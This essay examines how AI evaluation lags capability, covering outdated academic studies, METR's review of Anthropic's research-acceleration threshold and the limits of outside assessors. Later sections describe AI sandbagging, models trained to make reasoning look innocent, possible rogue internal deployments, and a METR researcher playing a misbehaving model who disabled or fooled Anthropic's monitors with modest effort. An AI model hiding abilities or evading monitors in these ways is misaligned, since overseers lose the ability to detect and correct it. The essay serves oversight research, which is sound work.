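*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) avoids the problem of test dates by measuring the age of the newest tested model at publication. The median age was 281 days across the 40 records selected, with medians of 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. However, three preprints posted on the same day used models between 455 and 722 days old.

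In a much larger study, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) analyzed 11,628 records from the medical database PubMed and attributed the lag more to researchers' choices than to slow publication. The average time from a model's release to the publication of a study evaluating it rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in the spring of 2026. Some increase was inevitable, because ChatGPT was only a few months old at the start.

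Randomized trials, usually the strongest kind of medical evidence, tested models that were typically 21 months old at publication, compared with 3 months for preprints. But among studies of model families that were still getting new releases, trials were no further behind than other designs. The overall difference arose because 62% of trials tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag to researchers' choice of models, not to how long their work takes.

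The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, partly because only 22 trials tested a model family that was still in development. A slow trial can also start with a current model that is discontinued before the results are published. If researchers started testing GPT-3.5 in 2023, when it was a reasonable choice, and published in 2025, this method would attribute the lag to their choice of model rather than to the slow trial.

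### Old results and general claims

A study of an old model can still be right about that model, and its conclusion may also hold for newer ones. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so they measured the gap but not how many findings would change with newer models. Studies are more likely to mislead readers when they generalize, and an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" as a whole instead of the models tested. The odds of this rose by 23% a year, which is about five percentage points when the share is 52.5%. The 52.5% estimate depends somewhat on judgment, since one human coder's labels give 50.2% and the other's give 58.6%.

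Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) gives the example of an Oxford study in which AI often gave people wrong health advice. The participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and OpenAI had since upgraded ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. But most of the errors came from how people asked their questions, and a better model won't necessarily fix that. Iacono similarly expects accuracy scores, rankings and claims about what AI cannot do to go out of date quickly, but findings about trust or working habits to last longer.

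Rankings can change within months. Prasad (2026), in *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, dismisses a medical comparison published in June 2026 as "already obsolete" because its last tests took place in February. At recent rates, models improve by about 4 or 5 ECI points in four months, which could easily reorder a list of competing products. An outdated ranking would not make everything else in the paper useless.

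Retesting a finding on newer models is a better guide to whether it still holds than the study's age. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis that reran the original prompts from 50 published observations of language model behavior on 20 newer models. Nearly half of the behaviors had mostly disappeared, including citing academic papers that don't exist. These lasted about 16 months after publication on average. Others persisted, and three became stronger, including models' preference for their own writing. The analysis mostly covered tendencies rather than abilities, but its mixed results are a good reason not to assume that an old finding no longer holds.

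### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. It covers the exact model version, the test date, reasoning, tools, scaffold, prompts and number of runs, and asks whether the conclusions match the evidence. They want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits any of three items:

- the exact model identifier
- whether the paper's claim concerns the best AI available, AI in ordinary use, or one tier of model
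- whether reasoning was on, if the model has that option

For most papers this would take about two extra sentences.

The test date is not one of the three items, which is odd given how much trouble missing dates caused the audit. Under the checklist's separate specification, the grounds for rejection are instead a missing model version or a missing date. Gringras and Salahshoor say they have not yet reconciled the two rules. Journals should require the date as well as the three items, because recording it takes researchers no effort and readers cannot reliably work it out later.

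Under GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioral science, researchers report the model version, date of access and exact prompts. Iacono proposes that authors also note any relevant new models when a journal accepts their paper, and rerun part of the work if the conclusion might change. Only three of his 40 records clearly included results updated with a newer model.

A checklist won't help much if journals don't enforce it. CONSORT-AI, a guideline for clinical trials of AI, already requires trials to report the algorithm's version. Yet of the 58 randomized trials in which Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a named model, only half gave enough detail to identify the version, though some of the others may have done so in the full text. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in 2028, which could show whether the gap has narrowed. They acknowledge that a different kind of study would be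 needed to show whether the checklist was the reason.

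## A threshold that may have been crossed before it was reported

Academic papers trail the best public models, and a company's strongest models are often unreleased. Outsiders can't test those, so they depend on what the company tells them. In 2026 METR got an unusually close look at Anthropic's statement about how much its Claude models were speeding up its own research.

Anthropic said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Its safety policy treats a doubling as a capability threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

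| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic publishes its first Risk Report. |
| May | METR judges that the report does not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. |
| July 15 | Cutoff date for the models in the next report. |
| By August 14 | Anthropic publishes that report and puts the speed-up below two. |
| August 12 to October 29 | METR studies Anthropic's internal data. |
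| November 5 | METR publishes its review of the August report and its own assessment. |
| November 10 | Anthropic says that it has met the threshold. |

METR's review came out 113 days after the cutoff date. If Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, its models would have improved as much in that time as they used to in 226 days.

### What counts as twice as fast

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced version 2.2 in February and dropped the company's unilateral commitments to pause development. It also introduced Risk Reports, due every three to six months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that because Anthropic can change the policy at any time, nothing in it is a real commitment and readers have to trust the company.

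The wording of the threshold also changed. In the February report, the test was whether a model could automate research. By April, Anthropic was also discussing what it would take to double the speed of AI progress, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among its policy changes. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic reaches the threshold when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) The threshold applies whether Anthropic has observed such a speed-up or only expects one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

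"Twice as fast" can mean twice last year's pace or twice the pace without AI. Suppose a company made 10 units of progress last year and 20 this year, and AI was responsible for 8 of the extra 10. The company is moving twice as fast as last year. But without AI it would have made 12 units this year, so AI has sped it up by a factor of only 20/12, or about 1.67. Two people could therefore agree on these numbers and still disagree about whether AI has doubled the company's speed.

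### The February report

In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of staff about their use of Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR wanted the framing changed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and METR's earlier research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to surveys of this kind.

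Small samples are a serious problem when the reassuring result is that nobody said yes. If a company asks 15 randomly chosen employees whether a model could do their job and all of them say no, up to about 18% of all staff might still say yes, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Anthropic was probably right in February that the risk was very low, but it had not published enough evidence for readers to tell. METR agreed with the conclusion mostly because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic released the model, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR says it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, but METR still found the support inadequate in its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

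METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. It asked Anthropic to report indicators that would give earlier warning. This objection looks even stronger in hindsight, because the acceleration METR found in November came mainly from AI helping human researchers.

### From productive staff to faster progress

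In April, Anthropic and Redwood Research disagreed over how much staff productivity would have to rise to double overall progress. Anthropic estimated that the uplift would have to be about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at about a fivefold speed-up in researchers' labor, compared with about 40-fold on Anthropic's view. It also reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies a requirement of about eightfold.

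A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the pace of progress rises as a power of labor speed:

progress speed-up = (labor speed-up)^a

The value of *a* is about 0.19 if doubling progress takes a 40-fold labor speed-up, 0.33 if it takes an eightfold one, and 0.43 if it takes a fivefold one. The table applies these values to the fourfold uplift in the April dispute and to two later figures from Anthropic staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the strongest internal model this autumn, double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

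| Labor speed-up needed to double progress | Progress if labor is 4× as fast | If 6× | If 12× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40× (Anthropic, April) | 1.3× | 1.4× | 1.6× |
| 8× (AI Futures Project) | 1.6× | 1.8× | 2.3× |
| 5× (Redwood Research) | 1.8× | 2.2× | 2.9× |

Even the 12-fold figure leaves progress well short of a doubling under Anthropic's assumption, while the sixfold figure is already past it under Redwood Research's. The formula is crude because it holds computing power and all else fixed, and the staff figures come from informal Slack polls, in which people can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them. But the choice of *a* matters as much as the poll results, so an outsider who knew only the polls could not tell which side of the threshold Anthropic was on.

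Benchmark scores had also begun to suggest an acceleration by April. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, it compared the recent slope of its capability index with the earlier slope. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.28, depending on where Anthropic split the trend. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for the new model, which made its score less certain. The ratio also doesn't prove that AI caused the acceleration, so it could be consistent with Anthropic's low estimate of the effect of staff productivity.

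### The August report

Tests were not much help by August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations had saturated. The company still had room for improvement on CoBench, an internal benchmark, where thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 50.3% and 62.8% against a mark of 85%.

The CoBench scores are reassuring only if 85% is the right threshold. METR's February objection applies here too, because a model that does badly on a research benchmark might still double the pace of research by writing code, fixing failed runs and trying out ideas for human researchers.

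Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes another of Anthropic's measures, an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Anthropic says Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, with human oversight. Claude led less than 1% of the measured work in February and 26% in August.

That rise is striking, but it is hard to convert into a speed-up. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest went at its old speed, the whole would take 74% as long, which is 1.35 times as fast. But AI was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, so much of the rest had presumably sped up too, by an amount the index doesn't measure.

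Anthropic concluded that it had not reached a doubling. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company compared its pace with what it would be without AI assistance. This is the stricter of the two meanings of a doubling, because it excludes any acceleration from hiring, computing power or new ideas.

### The public and private versions

METR's reviewers also saw a private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions' descriptions of the speed-up. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

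According to Brinsa, METR also used figures in the private report to calculate the acceleration implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got 1.97. Rodriguez gives the same number, but both accounts describe METR's review, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm what the private report said. METR reportedly suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

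If the quotations are accurate, the two versions don't contradict each other. A company can think that a number is probably below two but could well be above it. If it puts the chance of having crossed the threshold at 35%, for example, "not yet" is its honest best guess, but a reader who sees only those words will probably assume the chance is much lower.

The missing uncertainty matters because the threshold is meant to give an early warning, which should not wait until a crossing is more likely than not. With Astra that same month, OpenAI acted because it could not rule out a crossing. Anthropic publicly stated whether it believed the threshold had already been crossed, not whether it could rule that out.

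The 1.5% difference between 1.97 and 2 was also too small to measure, because different methods for estimating the speed-up give results that differ by far more than that.

### METR's own estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate document from the review, gives its own estimate of the acceleration. For 11 weeks METR had access to internal benchmark scores, training data on efficiency and computing power, staff surveys and records of AI use. It also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic shared more than METR had expected but withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them, so the assessment depends on Anthropic's own measurements.

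The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Treating 1.9 as the median and the upper part of the interval as roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above two. The scores alone therefore don't prove a doubling, though one is far too likely to dismiss.

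Even that interval is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The philosopher Toby Ord also objected that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that large runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that the ratio falls to about 1.4 once the analysis allows for such a jump.

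METR's overall judgement also draws on the interviews and on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Some members disagreed, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes.

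The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who supports the estimate, replied to Ord that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for it, just the part that Anthropic had left unredacted. This is a fair answer for anyone who trusts METR, but it gives everyone else nothing to check. The economist Karthik Tadepalli did test part of the case with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but the test convinced him.

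METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It judged that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. METR calls the 80% figure subjective, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

Whether METR's figures put Anthropic past the threshold depends on what "twice as fast" means. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.18 times the old rate. AI therefore sped up progress by a factor of 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. If the threshold strictly requires AI alone to double the rate, total progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate at the same 80% share, which is still within METR's overall range. The calculation assumes that AI gave no help in the earlier period, so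 its true contribution was probably somewhat larger.

Ajeya Cotra of METR read the policy less strictly. In a comment that appears in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she wrote that her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy together suggested that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed".

The assessment also leaves doubt about how far the acceleration extends. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up after a slow stretch, or may have tuned its models less to the benchmarks than its rivals had. Nearly all the evidence comes from tasks that software or a clear answer key can grade, so messier research may have sped up less. But scores can also miss real gains. Anthropic's mathematics scores had not risen much faster even as AI was solving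 famous open problems.

### What the unreleased models added

METR's estimate depends heavily on models the public had never used. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR dated each model from the day it became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

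These models help distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting change in speed. Suppose a company's models used to gain one point a month, and a new model scores six points above the old trend. That could be a single jump, or the rate could have doubled six months earlier. One model's score can't show which. But a model released six months later should still be six points above the old trend if the jump was a one-off, and 12 points above if the rate had doubled.

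thezvi points out that outsiders who had only the public models could reasonably argue that Mythos was a one-off, and notes that the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when the newer internal models were included. Both figures are below two and their uncertainty ranges overlap, so the increase is weak evidence by itself. The fact that several later models stayed on the steeper line is more convincing.

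The unreleased models therefore cause a kind of measurement lag that outside testers can't fix with better elicitation. Anthropic's employees were already using models relevant to the threshold while outside researchers were still debating the significance of the previous ones. Because the unreleased models were helping to build their successors, the risk covered by the threshold could grow during the delay.

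### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including much of the analysis of possible bottlenecks to faster progress. METR could tell readers where a redaction affected its conclusions, but not what had been removed. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

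Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, defended the redactions more fully in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give rivals a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off.

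This is a reasonable defense for withholding training methods or data on efficiency, because a competitor could learn a lot from knowing which changes had helped. The redactions also benefit Anthropic commercially, so outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous to publish.

But the defense doesn't explain the public wording in August. Competitors would have learned nothing about how to achieve the speed-up from a sentence that put it just below two, and possibly above. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review. If Brinsa quotes the private wording correctly, Anthropic let METR publish it in November, which suggests it was not too sensitive to publish in August either.

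### Explaining the August statement

The simplest explanation is honest uncertainty. Anthropic's central estimate was reportedly a little below two, and its staff disagreed about AI's share. People with no stake in the company's announcement had also guessed low. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, which he now says was seriously wrong.

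Slow indicators probably contributed as well. The clearest tests had saturated, and the trend in benchmark scores became clearer only as Models 3 and 4 arrived, after the report's July cutoff. Better indicators might have moved Anthropic's estimate above two sooner. But slow indicators can't explain why the public and private wording differed, because Anthropic wrote both versions from the same evidence.

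That difference looks more like selective reporting. Anthropic apparently knew that it might have crossed the threshold and left this out of the public sentence. It may have done so to protect its interests, or its writers may just have wanted a short and definite statement. No public drafts or internal messages show which explanation is right.

Anthropic had a motive to stay below the threshold, since crossing it would increase the pressure to finish expensive security and monitoring work. The motive is even stronger when a threshold is tied to a pause, because the people judging the evidence know that their conclusion could halt their company's work. In his post on version 3 of the policy, thezvi relays a critic's worry that Anthropic may not trust itself to measure such capabilities accurately. But Anthropic had dropped its unilateral pause commitments by August, so admitting that it had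 crossed the threshold would have had milder consequences than under the old policy.

Anthropic's other interests conflicted. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might be impressed by rapid progress or alarmed by the risks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, and a finding of rapid acceleration supports his argument. Anthropic also invited METR in and showed it the private report, which would be strange if it wanted to hide the estimate.

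Another reason to be suspicious of the August report is that Anthropic had also rewritten its threshold for novel weapons, as The Next Web notes. The old version covered AI that could "significantly help" people seeking such weapons, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said its models might provide significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. A company can have good reasons to replace a vague threshold with a more precise one. But if it does so as its models approach the threshold, it should publish its result under both versions, so that readers can tell whether a change in the result comes from the models or from the new wording.

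On November 10, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold for accelerated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not claim to have observed the required speed-up from its current models. Rodriguez reports that the company said it was evaluating the implications but had not said what it would do.

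Acting on expected progress is a sensible way to reduce lag, because safeguards take time to build. But if the same rule already applied in August, Anthropic had good grounds to expect a doubling soon, since it put its speed-up just below two, had trained Model 2 and had Model 3 on the way. It could then have reached its November conclusion about three months earlier, without proving that any current model had crossed the threshold. Its forecast may have changed with the later models, but it has not published enough to show this.

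The private wording makes selective reporting a more likely explanation than honest error alone, but it is not nearly enough to show that Anthropic set out to mislead. We also can't tell from this case how common such wording is. METR could compare the two versions only because Anthropic shared both and let it publish its findings. A company that kept its estimates private could have chosen the same words, or much worse ones, without anyone outside knowing.

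## What outside assessors can check

What an outside assessor can discover depends on what the developer provides. An assessor with enough access to see that a test is weak may still be unable to tell whether the developer reported only some of its results.

### What it takes to catch a misleading score

The developer of M, the invented model from earlier, reports that M completed one of ten hacking tasks. An assessor wants to know whether that score understates what M can do and, if so, why.

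The assessor first needs the released version of the model. A company can advertise one version's score and release another, as happened with Llama 4, and outsiders can detect this only by testing the released version. The assessor also needs a version that doesn't refuse requests, because a refusal can look like inability. METR received both the final version and one without guardrails for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

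With enough time and computing power, assessors can also detect weak elicitation, whatever its cause. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build their own scaffolds or rerun failures. In the invented example, going from one completed task to eight took 35 days. In a real case, Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Starting earlier gives assessors more time, but the model may change before its release.

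Deeper access can save some of that time. If M answers a multiple-choice question correctly 30% of the time, ten attempts give an estimate with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. An assessor who can see the probability M gives to each possible answer can read off the 30%. Seeing these probabilities doesn't help with a long hacking task, where success depends on thousands of steps.

Letting assessors train the model helps them expose sandbagging, because training on a few correct demonstrations can bring back an ability that the model was hiding. Charnock and colleagues call this level of access "grey-box". It lies between black-box access, where evaluators see only the model's outputs, and white-box access, where they can inspect and alter its internal workings.

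Reasoning traces can show whether M failed because it refused, ran out of tokens, or planned to fail. But traces are weak evidence if the developer has trained M to make its reasoning look innocent, so the assessor also needs information about training. That information could also reveal that the developer had trained M to do badly on hacking tests, or had trained it on the questions of a benchmark where the developer wanted a high score.

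None of this would catch a developer that scored eight out of ten in private but published a score of one out of ten. To detect that, the assessor needs the company's internal scores, including those from runs it left out. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure. At the lowest, the company answers yes-or-no questions about its results. At the next, it describes its methods and sample sizes. At the highest, it hands over full reports and transcripts.

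OpenAI has given METR the weakest kind of assurance, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Such a statement is only as reliable as the company is honest, but it has some value because a company that could otherwise hide contrary findings by omitting them would have to lie.

Finally, the assessor needs the right to publish. Otherwise a developer can receive an unwelcome finding and leave everyone else with the original score.

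### The assurance checklist

METR uses a checklist to try to obtain training information and internal results without seeing all of the records. It used the checklist with OpenAI for GPT-5 in 2025, and then a similar one with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes the full text of the second checklist, but not Anthropic's answers.

The checklist has ten main assumptions, and the company says whether it can confirm each one. Several concern the kinds of manipulation described above:

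- Nobody trained the model to silently reduce a relevant ability.
- Monitoring that should have detected sandbagging found none at any point in training.
- METR's access is good enough to match the best performance the company has seen internally.
- The company knows of no ability that depends on tools or settings it hasn't shared.
- The model was not penalized for reasoning about deception or other misbehavior.

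METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers. This safeguard takes little effort and is clever, because the people most likely to recognize a false answer would see it.

The pilot report was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. METR received the unredacted draft on August 20, 2025 and published its review on October 28, agreeing with the conclusion.

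METR's questions led Anthropic to correct at least one mistake. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR attributed the original answer to miscommunication inside the company. Over the process, METR's list shrank from 17 minor and six significant problems to nine minor and three significant ones, and some of the 12 that remained were new.

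METR also disagreed with Anthropic about elicitation. Anthropic described Opus 4 as unreliable on tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought it plausible that a very expensive scaffold, such as one that took a vote among 1,000 attempts, could make the model reliable on many hour-long software tasks. METR didn't think this would make Opus 4 dangerous. Still, the disagreement shows that a reviewer can question a developer's elicitation without running new tests.

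The process was much weaker against dishonesty. METR had asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but by publication it had interviewed only one. If one in ten of the relevant staff knew an answer was false and would say so, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 10% chance of uncovering it, and METR would need 22 interviews for a 90% chance. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into each model. It acknowledged that it had taken many claims on good faith and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

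### Four companies at once

The Frontier Risk Report, which METR published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), all four gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared unpublished information, such as how they used those models. METR combined six benchmarks with eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems.

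METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

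Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitoring software with modest effort. But the software would have caught the plan almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes. METR therefore thought the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat, because those models plan in writing.

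Reviewing companies at regular intervals rather than at each release also covers the months when a company uses a model only internally. But if METR finished collecting data on March 31, the report came out 49 days later. Time horizons that double every 89 days would grow by nearly half in that time.

### Who decides what the public sees

Reuters had reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking a lot of control over what outside reviewers could publish. On October 15, Anthropic announced more generous terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes six METR employees with office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants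 s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says it will try to share architecture when a question requires it.

These terms apply only to METR. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and assessors on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI's arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire followed on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering model checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. Each assessor has a fixed assignment, and the terms differ.

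| Assessor and developer | Can the developer block publication? | Redactions | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation for OpenAI (June 2026) | Yes. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. | Part of the approval | Part of the approval |
| First tier at Anthropic (SecureBio) | Yes | Part of the approval | Part of the approval |
| Second tier at Anthropic | No | Allowed, but the assessor can object publicly | None reported |
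| Third tier at Anthropic (METR) | No | Narrow categories set in advance, and METR can object publicly | None reported |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Only for what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable | OpenAI can request them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Yes, for results about internal-only models | Confidential information | OpenAI can request them |

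The rule on employees matters most for selective reporting. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi quotes Apollo as saying it can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that M had completed eight tasks in a private test. Apollo could rerun the test and publish its own result, but that would not prove OpenAI had known. If OpenAI refused to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. That would be better than reporting nothing, though readers would have to guess why OpenAI had refused.

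OpenAI also influences which employees the assessors meet. If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages either. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

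Critics had expected more because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. These terms do not meet that promise. The assignments are also poorly suited to addressing misleading capability scores. Apollo is looking for signs that models work against their developers, METR is studying misbehavior in one large training run, Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is mostly helping OpenAI's own researchers understand what happens inside models. As Zvi points out, nobody is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

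Anthropic's terms are clearly better as written, but a company without a veto can still remove a lot from a report, as Anthropic did with METR's report on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. That report was a separate project under its own terms, so the embedded team's first reports will be a fairer test of Anthropic's terms.

### What developers disclose without an assessor

Most models never get this kind of scrutiny, so readers have to rely on what the developer publishes. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of twelve companies, which reveal little about how the companies analyze risk. The median score for risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds and deciding how much risk is acceptable, was 17%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored only 39%. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened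 their commitments without a change log or an explanation, so outsiders couldn't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

AI companies sometimes publish the report on a new model late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the following month without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard of what AI companies disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from the index's revised questions and the addition of companies such as xAI and DeepSeek.

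Two reporting standards could make omissions easier to see. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes STREAM, which sets out what a company should publish to show that its tests were rigorous. STREAM so far focuses on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. METR staff contributed to both standards.

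A reporting standard works against selective reporting in the same way as a checklist for academic papers. If a company has to state its scaffold, token budget and number of attempts, a reader can see whether it stopped early. But the company could still fill in every field truthfully for only the run it chose to publish, so the standard would also have to require a list of all its runs.

### Leaving room below the threshold

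A developer can also allow for weak elicitation by acting before a test score reaches the threshold. The gap between the score that triggers action and the threshold is a safety margin.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, specified the size of this margin in effective compute, an estimate of how much computation a model's performance would have required with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase and to set its warning level a factor of six below the danger level. In the worst case, a model would test just below the warning level and then grow fourfold before the next test, leaving only a factor of 1.5 to cover errors in elicitation. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, also promised a buffer but did not specify its size.

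Newer policies leave more to judgment. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research applies when the company *expects* the speed-up, and OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra as soon as it couldn't rule out a threshold crossing. Both approaches provide a kind of safety margin, and they may allow for unusual evidence better than a fixed number would. But outsiders can't check whether a company has left enough margin if it never says how much it meant to leave. Stelling and colleagues say thresholds should include safety margins, and they scored each of the twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

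The lag formula can be turned around to size a margin. Let *T* be the threshold, *k* the factor by which testers underestimate a model, *D* the doubling time of ability, and *L* the days from one round of tests until the safeguards that follow the next round are in place. Developers should act when the measured time horizon reaches

alarm level = T / (k × 2^(L/D))

Suppose the threshold is a 40-hour horizon and the company tests every 90 days. As in the example of model M, it then needs 21 days to run the tests and publish, and 28 days to put safeguards in place, so *L* is 90 + 21 + 28 = 139 days.

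| Underestimate (*k*) | Alarm level if D = 89 days | Alarm level if D = 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect elicitation) | 13.6 hours | 19.2 hours |
| 2 | 6.8 hours | 9.6 hours |
| 7 | 1.9 hours | 2.7 hours |

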